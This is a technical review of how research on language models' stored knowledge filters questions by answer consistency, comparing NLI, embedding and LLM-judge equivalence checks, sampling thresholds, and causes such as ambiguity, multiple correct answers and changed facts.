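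An equivalence check also creates more chances for error. For seven matching answers to end up in one group, each of the six later answers must pass a test against the first in both directions, which makes 12 tests. If each test is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 12 are right in 89% of cases. At 95% accuracy per test, that falls to 54%. A good classifier can therefore still produce bad groups, although real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one oddly worded first answer could fail to match all the others.

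The two figures also measure different things. The 99% is the share of verdicts that matched a human's judgment of whether the text supported the claim, while the 0.291 is an average probability on pairs that should count as the same answer. A classifier could agree with people about entailment in every case and still score badly on the second measure, because "Charles Darwin wrote it" doesn't entail the date.

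The 99% accuracy figure comes from 200 texts, two of which the classifier mislabelled. Xie and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 were supportive. If 90% were, labelling every text supportive would score 90%. They also don't report whether the two errors were wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, and only wrong rejections make the check discard questions it should keep. If the classifier rejected 40 of the 200 texts and both errors were among them, 5% of its rejections would be wrong. That error rate could matter, because the check removed 3,076 of ChatGPT's PopQA questions.

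### Shorter answers and embeddings

One remedy is to reduce each answer to its essential part before comparing. Pishehvar and colleagues extract either the final number or the last sentence. With this step, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.871 at spotting a small model's errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Numbers are easy to extract and compare, but facts are harder. If a model names Canberra first and adds details afterwards, the last sentence is the wrong part to keep. Chejarla avoided this problem by asking for a short answer in the prompt, but a small NLI model sometimes merges different names when they appear without context. String comparison avoids those merges but treats "yale" and "yale university" as different answers.

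Another option is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Grewal and colleagues average it over all pairs of answers, so no pair needs a yes-or-no verdict. This also takes less computation, because with ten answers an NLI model must process 45 pairs in both directions, whereas an embedding model processes each answer once.

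Ordinary embeddings represent the topic and wording of a text more than the one fact that matters. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and had a language model change only the key fact, for instance from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The average similarity between the embeddings of the two versions was 0.91. Their method trains the same embedding model further on groups of three answers to one question, two right and one wrong. Training pulls the right answers together and pushes the wrong one away, so the embeddings have to reflect the part that differs.

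| Pair of answers | Desired score | Standard method | Hoche and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | High | 0.29 (NLI model) | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference answer | High | 0.27 (NLI model) | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Low | 0.91 (embeddings) | 0.45 |

The new method is better on all three, but the margin is sometimes small. The threshold for grouping two answers was 0.5, so many pairs in the last two rows presumably fall on the wrong side of it. The training examples also never included two wrong answers that agree, which is a gap for anyone studying answers from memory, since the wrong ones matter too. Hoche and colleagues argue that the method learns whether two answers agree, not whether they are true. They illustrate this with a single example, in which two ways of naming Madrid as the capital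 of France score 0.980 and two ways of naming Paris score 0.975.

NLI models look better in a comparison with human judgement. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) had a person group the answers to each question and measured how closely automatic groupings matched. It tested mutual entailment with an NLI model, mutual entailment with a language model as the classifier, and grouping by embeddings. Across six scores, where 1 is a perfect match, all three methods fell between 0.60 and 0.89, and none was best on every score. The NLI model's weakness therefore seems to depend heavily on the answers, and is greatest when some are bare names and others are long sentences.

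### Language models as judges

A researcher can also ask a language model whether two answers agree. The model handles fragments and differences in length, and the researcher can instruct it to ignore extra detail. But the model's own stored knowledge can affect its verdict, which should depend only on the texts.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured this effect in a closely related task, where the judge decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a false one. In the random version, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. When the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the reference "Shere Khan" became "Bing Russell". They also wrote one sentence giving the original answer and another giving the replacement. With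 "Bing Russell" as the reference, a judge that followed its instructions would accept the Bing Russell sentence and reject the Shere Khan sentence.

In the random version, all 13 judges gave the right verdict at least 92% of the time with the original references, but many did far worse with the swapped references. The table shows results for random swaps on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

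| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the false reference | Rejected the true answer that didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 96.2% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 92.6% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the answers that agreed with the reference it was given. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B mostly avoided this mistake but more often made the opposite one, accepting a true answer that contradicted the reference in 29% of cases, and in 76% of cases on science questions. GPT-5 was barely affected, and its overall accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

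Lee and colleagues tested whether stored knowledge caused the loss of accuracy. They took questions that a judge answered differently from the dataset and used the judge's own answer as the new reference. The loss almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a changed reference as long as it agreed with what they would have answered. The loss was also larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have stored firmly.

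Some of the effect may come from the absurdity of the random swaps. If the reference names an actor as Mowgli's enemy, a judge could reasonably treat it as a likely mistake. When GPT-5 wrote plausible false references instead, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the matching answers on NQ-Open, up from 26.8%. Simply comparing the text of each answer with its reference would still accept far more of them.

Better instructions helped only in part. On NQ-Open with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy was 37.3 points lower with the false references than with the originals. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 22.5 points, but asking it to reason step by step widened the gap slightly, to 40.3. Lee and colleagues examined 50 cases where step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge used its own knowledge to argue against the reference.

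An equivalence check has no reference answer, but the judge's stored answer could still affect the verdict when two samples agree on a false answer. If a model twice names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, a judge that has stored Otto Preminger might mark the answers as wrong instead of the same. The filter would then discard false answers from memory more often than true ones, which would bias any study that meant to keep both. None of these studies measured this directly. It would be a particular concern when the judge is not the model under test, because the two models may have stored different answers.

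Researchers could reduce the risk by showing the judge the two answers without the question, so that it is less likely to recall an answer of its own. This may reduce performance only slightly. When Hoche and colleagues left the question out of their own comparison method, its average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742. But for some pairs, such as "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", the right verdict depends on the question.

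## How is agreement across repeated answers measured?

A researcher who can tell whether two answers match still has to decide what to change each time the question is asked and how many answers must agree. Depending on these decisions, the same model can pass half of its questions or only a tenth.

### What can change between askings

In repeat sampling, the researcher sends the same prompt repeatedly, and only the random draw changes. If the answers agree, one answer probably has most of the probability for that prompt and temperature. Other prompts might still produce a different answer.

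A rewording check asks for the same fact in different words. Agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on one particular phrasing, which repeatedly sampling the same prompt can't show. The check also works at temperature zero, where repeating an identical prompt should give the same answer.

The researcher can also compare a direct answer with one reached in steps. They might ask in a single prompt which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, then ask in separate prompts for the founding members, their capitals, and the northernmost of those capitals. If both methods give the same country, the direct answer fits the other facts the model produces. A mismatch could mean that the model lacks one of the facts, or that it has them all and fails to combine them.

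A researcher can show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct. Confirming an answer is usually easier than producing one, because the model doesn't have to find it. But a "yes" may only mean that the model tends to agree with users.

How often a model gives an answer can differ from how readily it confirms that answer, even when it knows the subject perfectly. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that when a question has several right answers, the model's probability is divided among them. A model asked to name a Swedish city might say Stockholm half the time and Malmö or Uppsala the rest, but it should confirm all three. Repeated sampling would make this model look unsure, so the method works best on questions with only one right answer.

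### Three answers out of five

*ParamMute*, which presents a method for making models follow the documents they are given, tests models on questions where their answer from memory contradicts an accurate passage. The test, called CoFaithfulQA, is built from six existing datasets. The paper's procedure asks a model each question five times without documents, requesting a brief answer with supporting evidence, and keeps the question if at least three answers agree. The most frequent answer counts as the memory answer. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compare that answer with the passage, and a conflict is recorded only if both find one.

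| Dataset | Questions | Kept by the 3-of-5 rule | Conflicts with the passage | Conflicts as a share of kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 4,212 | 30% | 886 | 70% |
| SQuAD | 10,490 | 48% | 2,225 | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 5,901 | 50% | 1,427 | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 7,314 | 60% | 1,409 | 32% |
| SearchQA | 16,980 | 71% | 1,441 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 7,785 | 85% | 767 | 12% |

The wide range in the third column probably reflects the questions as much as the model's knowledge. Trivia questions make sense on their own, whereas the NewsQA questions were written about particular news articles, and many must be hard to interpret without them. Agreement was also a poor guide to truth on NewsQA, where 70% of the repeatable answers contradicted the passage.

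For Natural Questions, the paper reports 572 conflicts in one table and 1,409 in another. The larger number is almost certainly right, because it is the only one that adds up with the paper's other counts, and it also fits the main results. For example, a reported score of 53.09% is 748 out of 1,409, but no whole number out of 572 gives that percentage.

The researchers then tested whether agreement predicts how a model responds to a passage that contradicts its memory answer. They grouped the questions by how often the most frequent answer had appeared. The more often it had appeared, the more often the model kept to it after being given the passage. When no answer had appeared twice, only 3% of the model's replies matched the memory answer. The researchers conclude that a model may follow a passage merely because it is unsure, so they filter out unstable answers.

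Part of this pattern comes from the measurement itself. If all five answers differ, the recorded memory answer is one of them, and a model that ignored the passage would repeat it at most about a fifth of the time. If a model ignored the passage on 15% of questions, however stable its answers were, its replies would match the memory answer about 3% of the time when all five answers differ and 15% of the time when all five agree. The share of replies matching the passage also fell as agreement rose, which is stronger evidence because this arithmetic alone wouldn't produce it.

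A small follow-up supports the same conclusion. Among 50 errors by a model trained with the method, the researchers found 11 in which it had returned to its own knowledge. They generated five more answers to each of those questions, and for 8 of the questions the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

### What a rule lets through

Suppose a model gives its leading answer with probability p on every attempt, independently of the other attempts. The chance that at least m of n attempts give that answer is

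P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The table compares the 3-of-5 rule with a stricter one that requires nine matching answers out of ten.

| Probability of the leading answer | Passes 3 of 5 | Passes 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 74% |
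| 0.95 | 99.9% | 91% |

When the most likely answer appears fewer than three times in five samples, the outcome depends on how the other answers are distributed. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.6 and the rest is spread over many alternatives, the 3-of-5 rule discards the question about 32% of the time. If a single alternative has the other 0.4, the rule never discards the question, but it records that alternative as the memory answer the same 32% of the time.

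The 3-of-5 rule filters out nothing on true-or-false questions unless the model can abstain, because five answers of two kinds always contain a majority. Random guesses pass the 9-of-10 rule on about 2% of these questions. With four options, random guesses pass the 3-of-5 rule 41% of the time and the 9-of-10 rule about once in 8,500 questions.

These figures are for a model that guesses each answer equally often, which real models often don't. If a model has stored nothing about a set of questions but answers each one "true" 80% of the time, it would pass the 9-of-10 rule on 38% of them.

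### Nine answers out of ten, at three temperatures

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* introduced the 9-of-10 rule for multiple-choice tests in September 2025. The researchers calculated that, to pass almost every time, a model must pick an answer with a probability of 0.93 if six of ten answers have to match, 0.99 if nine do, and more than 0.9999 if all ten do. They considered the six-match rule too lenient and the ten-match rule excessive. The test can often stop early, since nine identical answers guarantee a pass and three different ones guarantee a failure.

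A model that picks its answer with a probability of 0.99 will nearly always pass, but a model that passes may have a much lower probability, since a model at 0.8 still passes 38% of the time. The calculation therefore doesn't support the paper's description of a model that passes as equivalent to one with a probability of 0.99.

The pass rate also depends on the temperature. If a question has two possible one-token answers and the leading one has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, its probability is 0.88 at temperature 0.7 and 0.99 at 0.3. The leading answer's chance of passing the 9-of-10 rule rises from 38% to 65% and then to 99.6%.

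The researchers found the same effect on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question. The table shows the share of questions that passed.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

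Between the lowest and highest temperatures, Llama 3 8B Instruct's average accuracy over single answers fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, but the share of questions that passed fell from 79% to 50%. A study that reports a pass rate without the temperature therefore omits a major influence on the result.

Raising the temperature works much like raising the threshold. It increased Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on questions that passed the consistency filter from 73% to 86%. But on MedQA, a medical exam with five options per question, it lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy on such questions from 29% to 19%, about what random guessing would score.

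If the required share stays at 90%, taking more samples more reliably separates answers with a probability above 0.9 from those below it. A leading answer with a probability of 0.8 passes a 9-of-10 rule 38% of the time but a 90-of-100 rule less than 1% of the time. At a probability of 0.95, the pass rate rises from 91% to 99%. The 90-of-100 rule requires ten times as much sampling, however, and the extra samples don't help determine where the threshold should be.

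### Asking the model to confirm

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, had models judge answers instead of producing them. They started with about 13,700 questions that have conflicting acceptable answers, showed the model each answer, and asked whether it was correct, using several wordings at temperature zero. They kept a question only if the model accepted one answer and rejected the other under every wording.

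Requiring the model to reject one of the two answers guards against sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user asserts. A model that says "yes" to everything accepts both answers and fails the check. Sun and colleagues write that this requirement reduces sycophancy's effect but does not remove it, and they treat the questions that pass as a conservative lower bound on what the model believes.

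The bound seems to be more conservative for some models than for others. GPT-5.2 passed on 7,250 questions (53%), Qwen2.5 7B on 6,217, the larger Qwen2.5 14B on only 4,250, and OLMo2 7B on 177 (1.3%). OLMo2's count is probably so low because it often accepted or rejected both answers, or changed its verdict with the wording, and not because it had stored so few answers. The counts are therefore a poor way to compare how much different models have stored.

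A model doesn't always choose an answer it has confirmed. In a later test, Sun and colleagues gave the models four options and told them to rely on their own beliefs. Even when the prompt included a passage supporting the confirmed answer, Mistral 7B chose that answer only 63% of the time, and GPT-5.2 chose it 89%.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, when models judge their own answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested this on 10 models and 3,951 cases, and found that agreement varied with the model and the type of test. In one case, a Gemini 2.5 model wrote an example with a list of its attributes, then judged that the example didn't have all of them. The paper corrected the agreement rates for chance before comparing tests, since a random "yes" or "no" matches far more often than a random choice among several options.

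### Direct answers and answers in steps

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, compared two ways of getting answers from nine models, using 1,433 questions that each require several facts. Each model answered the question directly and then worked through a fixed series of smaller questions. The researchers checked every series by hand, so a badly designed series shouldn't explain a disagreement between the two answers. Sampling shouldn't explain much of it either, because all the models except GPT-5.1 ran at temperature zero.

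They summarise the results in a "reliability multiplier", the number of correct direct answers on questions where the two routes agree, divided by the number where they disagree. This is hard to interpret because it rises with the overall rate of agreement. If the routes agreed on 94% of questions, the multiplier would be about 16 even if agreement were unrelated to correctness. The last two columns below avoid this problem by giving the accuracy of the direct answers in each group, calculated from the published figures for the version that puts all the steps in one prompt.

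| Model and dataset | Routes agree | Reliability multiplier | Right when routes agree | Right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Mintaka | 94% | 42.0 | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 65% | 5.3 | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 48% | 10.2 | 86% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue | 26% | 1.7 | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B, MuSiQue | 13% | 0.6 | 34% | 8% |

Qwen3 8B's direct answers were about four times as likely to be right when the routes agreed, although its multiplier of 0.6 seems to suggest that agreement is a bad sign. Agreement was useful evidence in all five cases. But on MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 was still wrong 30% of the time when the routes agreed, because comparing routes can't catch an error that the model makes both ways.

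When a frontier model's direct and step-by-step answers disagreed, both were wrong in about 67% of cases. Madhwal and colleagues attribute these cases to missing knowledge. In other cases, the steps brought out facts that the direct answer had missed. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 2002 when asked directly when work began on the world's second longest road tunnel. When taken through the steps, it named the Yamate Tunnel and gave the right year, 1992. Discarding this question because the answers disagreed would exclude a fact that the model could produce.

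The step-by-step answer can also be wrong when the direct answer is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct birth date for the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier*, but named the wrong artist when it answered in steps. It may have linked the title directly to the date or made a lucky guess, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

### Choosing which errors to accept

Madhwal and colleagues also tested repeat sampling. They sampled seven direct answers per question and flagged the question as unreliable if fewer than four matched. On Bamboogle, this caught only 2% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.3 70B, while comparing the two routes caught 90%. Much of the difference came from the lenient threshold. They tried every threshold from one to seven and found that requiring six or seven matches best balanced catching errors with leaving right answers unflagged. With the best threshold,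 repeat sampling caught 55% of Llama's errors across three datasets, while comparing routes caught 88%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat sampling caught 68% and comparing routes caught 55%.

A threshold can also apply to correct answers instead of matching ones. Luo and colleagues kept a question only if each of their five models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time, and 86 of 142 questions passed. Requiring all five models to meet the threshold is stricter than requiring it of one. If each model independently met it on 90% of the questions, all five would meet it on only 59%, close to the 61% observed. Like any rule based on correct answers, this one also removes falsehoods that a model has stored.

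No threshold keeps every stored answer and removes every guess. Suppose a model answers 1,000 true-or-false questions. It has stored the answers to 700 and gives each one 90% of the time. On the other 300, it guesses at random each time. The 3-of-5 rule keeps all 1,000 questions, including the 300 guesses. The 9-of-10 rule keeps only about 6 guesses, but it also discards about 185 of the 700 stored answers. That loss might be acceptable in a study of knowledge conflicts, where it helps keep guesses out, but counting the surviving answers to estimate how much the model had stored would give a total about a quarter too low.

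## When does a filter misread an answer that was right or stable?

Xie and colleagues published four examples of questions that failed the own-passage check because the model changed its answer. In three of them, the model's first answer was right, or right on one reading of the question.

### Four discarded questions

ChatGPT correctly named Trudie Styler as the mother of Eliot Sumner. Its supporting passage described Styler as the wife of the musician Sting, Sumner's father, but never said that she is Sumner's mother. When ChatGPT then had to answer from that passage, it replied that the information did not mention Sumner's mother. This was a careful reading, since a father's wife can be a stepmother. The support check, one step earlier, should have removed the passage for the same reason. If the question went through the steps in order, the NLI model failed to remove the passage, and the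 own-passage check then detected a flaw in the passage rather than a weak memory.

Changes from a definite answer to "unknown", like this one, made up about 10% of ChatGPT's changed answers on PopQA and 57% on StrategyQA. Only about three in ten of these changes started from a right answer. GPT-4 never made this kind of change.

GPT-4 named Paul Dini as the author of the comic series *Countdown to Final Crisis*. After reading its own passage, which also lists four other writers, it called Dini the main author and added the others. Both answers name Dini, and the second only adds detail. Added detail also causes problems for equivalence checks.

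GPT-4 also changed its answer on whether you can only see a hippopotamus in Africa, from "true" to "false". With its first answer, it explained that hippos live wild only in Africa, though zoos elsewhere keep them. That explanation supports "true" if the question is about wild animals and "false" if zoos count, so GPT-4 may have changed its reading of "only" without changing any belief about hippos.

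The fourth discard looks justified. When asked whether an NBA game could be completed within the Six-Day War, ChatGPT answered "false". It explained that the war lasted six days and a game takes about two hours, then concluded that a game would not fit. When given this explanation, it answered "true". The first answer was a slip in reasoning, and a study of knowledge conflicts shouldn't treat it as something the model has stored. But ChatGPT stated both facts correctly, so the discard doesn't show that it lacked them.

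Xie and colleagues don't report how they chose the four examples, so three in four isn't an error rate.

### Five causes and a test for each

The first three examples have different causes, and two more appear in other studies. A researcher can test for each cause by changing one thing and asking the model again.

| Cause | Example | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete passage | Sumner's mother | Ask several times without the passage | The model gives the same answer every time |
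| Difference of detail or precision | "Author" and "main author" | Ask again and specify how much detail to give | The answers now match |
| Ambiguous question | Hippos in Africa | Write out each reading and ask it separately | Answers agree within a reading and differ between readings |
| Several correct answers | Factions in a civil war | Ask for all the answers | The model gives the same correct list each time |
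| Fact that has changed | A country's head of state | Add a date | The answer changes with the date, and correctly |

A model that is guessing should fail these tests, because its answers would keep varying or would be wrong.

Separate tests are necessary because the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to its cause. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, used AmbigQA, a dataset that labels questions as ambiguous or not. One question, about what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, could be answered "anagram" or "dyslexia". With answers from Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance. High entropy predicted wrong answers well on unambiguous questions but poorly on ambiguous ones.

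A comparison that is more lenient about detail can prevent false discards like the Dini question. The grading prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) accepts an answer that is more or less specific than the reference if it still answers the question correctly. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), annotators counted two answers as consistent even if they agreed only in part. But when nobody knows the right answer, a lenient comparison would also pass a model that guesses "France" once and "Europe" once.

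**Ambiguity.** Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, measure how much clarifying a question reduces the spread of answers. For a single model, their measure is

G = H(pooled) − Σ w(r) H(r),

where H(r) is the entropy of the answers to reading r, w(r) is the weight of that reading, and H(pooled) is the entropy of all the answers together. Suppose a model always answers the hippo question "true" for wild animals and "false" when zoos count. With equal weights, the pooled entropy is 0.69 and the entropy within each reading is 0, so G is 0.69. If the model guesses at random on both readings, all three entropies are 0.69 and G is 0.

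On 1,971 AmbigQA questions, G identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the models, while total entropy scored about 0.52. A researcher who relied on G would still misclassify many questions. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers are often unnecessary or misleading for detecting ambiguity, and its method looks only at a question's possible readings. That method's average AUROC was 0.63 on the paper's own set of tests.

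**Several correct answers.** Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, directly compared this cause with ambiguity. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer. They tested how well 16 uncertainty measures ranked five models' right answers above their wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on single-answer questions and 0.43 on questions with several answers. The score for the models' stated confidence fell further, from 0.61 to 0.26.

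When a question has several correct answers, as with the request for a Swedish city, a right answer tends to look uncertain. An ambiguous question can make a model look more certain than it is, because the model may answer the same reading every time. A consistency filter would therefore discard many good questions that have several correct answers and keep many bad questions that are ambiguous.

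A model that knows both factions and names each half the time passes the 9-of-10 rule on only about 2% of such questions, no more often than a model guessing between "true" and "false". The 3-of-5 rule always keeps the faction question but records only one faction as the memory answer, and a conflict study might then use the other as the contradicting answer. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training models to be more factual, similarly classifies a model as having insufficient mastery of a fact if its sampled answers include a right one but don't all mean the same thing. A model that alternated between two right answers would get that label too.

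One such question, about the genre of *The Fly*, passed Xie and colleagues' whole filter. The memory answer was science fiction horror and the contradicting answer was romance, but a film can be both. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model kept its memory answer despite a counter-memory, and attributed 34 to ambiguity, common-sense questions or questions that suggest their own answer.

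### How common are such questions?

Estimates of how many questions have more than one acceptable answer differ widely, even for the same dataset. *A²Search* (2025) collected answers from five search-based models and checked automatically whether evidence supported any alternative to the reference answer. It found supported alternatives for 14.7% of PopQA questions, 12.7% of Natural Questions and 7.0% of TriviaQA. But *AmbigQA*, which looked for multiple readings, found ambiguity in more than half of the questions it took from Natural Questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share for TriviaQA at about 16%. The *A²Search* figures are probably lower because a question counts only if one of the models gives the alternative answer.

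Questions generated from templates are especially at risk. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) audited two datasets of questions about pictures and judged 59% of one and 47% of the other ambiguous. It attributes this mainly to automatic generation, which drops qualifiers. "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or diameter, and "North America" and "United States" could both be correct answers to a question about where an animal lives. PopQA's questions also come from templates, but they are about named subjects and may be ambiguous less often.

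### Old and new answers in the same model

A model may have stored both the earlier and the later holder of a post, so a question that gives no date can produce either name. Hossain, Saha and colleagues looked for such pairs in four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026). They took 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches.

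For each handover, they compared the model's probabilities for the two names after an undated question ("Who is…?") and after one with a date from the new holder's term ("As of…, who was…?"). They counted a conflict if the old name was more probable after the undated question and the new name was more probable after the dated one.

They also needed to exclude cases where the model had never stored the newer fact. Their recovery filter keeps a question only if

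(1/n) Σ log p(t_i) ≥ −3,

where t_1 to t_n are the tokens of the newer name and p(t_i) is the probability of each after the dated question and the preceding tokens. The threshold corresponds to a geometric mean of about 5% per token.

The last two columns below show how often adding the date changed the favoured name from old to new and from new to old. The new-to-old figures are calculated from the published rates.

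| Model | Kept by the recovery filter | Conflicts among kept questions | Old to new, all questions | New to old, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 2.8% |

If the dated wording only added noise, it should change about as many answers from new to old as from old to new. The smallest model's changes were nearly balanced in this way, so many of its apparent conflicts may not reflect two stored facts. The evidence for two stored facts is better for Llama, where changes towards the newer name were more than twice as common as changes towards the older one.

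In the conflicts that passed the recovery filter, putting a date before the ordinary question made the newer name more likely than the old one in 61–81% of cases. Some of this success comes from selection, because Hossain and colleagues had chosen these questions based on their response to another dated wording. Still, telling the model to give the current fact, without naming a date, worked in only 15–42% of the same cases, so a date is a much better test than a general request for up-to-date information.

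The recovery filter is also fairly lenient. The threshold applies to the average over a name's tokens, so a two-token name can pass with a total probability of 0.25% and a three-token name with 0.012%. Once a model has produced a famous first name, the surname is often easy to predict, which raises the average. Hossain and colleagues tried thresholds from −2.5 to −3.5 and found that the models ranked in the same order, but the share of questions kept for the smallest model varied from 19% to 40%.

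When the models wrote freely, they rarely gave the newer name. With a date before the question, it appeared in 1–15% of replies to the conflict questions. Many replies gave the post instead of a name. For example, one model answered that Sri Lanka's head of state is the President. These models had no training in following instructions, which probably explains much of the gap between their probabilities and their replies. A higher probability for the newer name shows that a model ranks it above the older one, but doesn't show whether the model can produce a stored fact at all.

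A consistency filter's result depends on how the model divides probability between the two names. If they are about equally likely, samples will disagree and the filter may discard the question even though the model has stored both facts. If the old name is much more likely, the filter will keep it as the memory answer, and a passage naming the successor will count as a counter-memory even though the model has stored the successor too. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect conflicts from the models' internal activity, but their classifier's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. Researchers can more easily add dates to their questions or leave out time-dependent ones, as *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* does.

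### Two accounts of one fact

Sources also disagree about facts that have not changed. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built ElephantBench from such disagreements. For each of its 1,094 questions, independent web sources support at least two answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Many of the questions ask about the same disagreement in different words, so the set covers about 400 separate disagreements.

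Pan and colleagues asked 32 models the questions without giving them documents or search tools, and told them to list every value they recalled if reputable sources differed. A response counted as complete if it included all the verified answers and no wrong ones.

| Model | All accounts | Only some accounts | None, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
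| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models could therefore give more than one account of about half the disputed facts. Of the 32 models, 18 gave both dates for Mother Teresa, typically explaining that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th.

An incomplete response doesn't show that the model lacks the other account. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete responses was 14 percentage points higher with reasoning on than with it off or at its lowest setting, although its weights were the same. Reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect in small models. Qwen3.5 4B gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death, 4 and 5 August 1962, when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on it gave only 5 August and added that no reputable source reports another date.

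Most closed-book tests ask for a single answer and don't invite the model to mention a disagreement. A model that has stored both of Mother Teresa's dates might then alternate between them, causing a consistency filter to discard a question it would keep for a less informed model that has stored only one. Pan and colleagues didn't run such a filter, so their results show that this could happen but not how often.

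### When is it harmless to lose good questions?

Researchers could reply that a strict filter is meant to lose some good questions in order to keep guesses out. This is a good defence if the losses are few or if the lost questions resemble the ones that remain. Suppose a study measures the percentage of questions on which a model keeps its memory answer. If a filter wrongly discards a share d of the good questions, the result for all the good questions differs from the result for the remaining ones by

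d × (result for lost questions − result for remaining questions).

Even if all of ChatGPT's PopQA discards in the own-passage check had been mistakes, d would be 4.7%, and such a percentage could have changed by at most 4.7 points. The support check discarded 25% of the questions that reached it, so its mistakes could have had a much larger effect. But if the lost questions were typical, the change would be close to zero in both cases.

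The defence is weaker when the causes of misjudgement are more common for some kinds of fact than others. A person has one birthplace but may have several occupations, and PopQA asks about both. If a model knows the answers to 500 questions of each type, and a filter keeps 95% of the birthplace questions and 40% of the occupation questions, the share of occupation questions falls from half to about 30%. Raising the threshold would probably make the imbalance worse, because it removes more of the questions where the probability is split among several correct answers.

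The risk is also greater for facts about some posts than about others. Hossain and colleagues found that old and new names conflicted in Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of all questions about heads of state, compared with 7.3% across all five posts. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 or 2021.

A filter can misread answers about rare facts because the questions are worse. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of 557 questions about obscure Wikidata facts that led to changes in 119 of them (21%): 64 needed a country or region to identify the subject, 51 needed replacing, and 4 had wrong reference answers. By contrast, Calderon and colleagues removed fewer than 2% of their facts after a manual review, but they mainly reviewed facts that every frontier model had got wrong in at least one question, so they could have missed flaws in the others.

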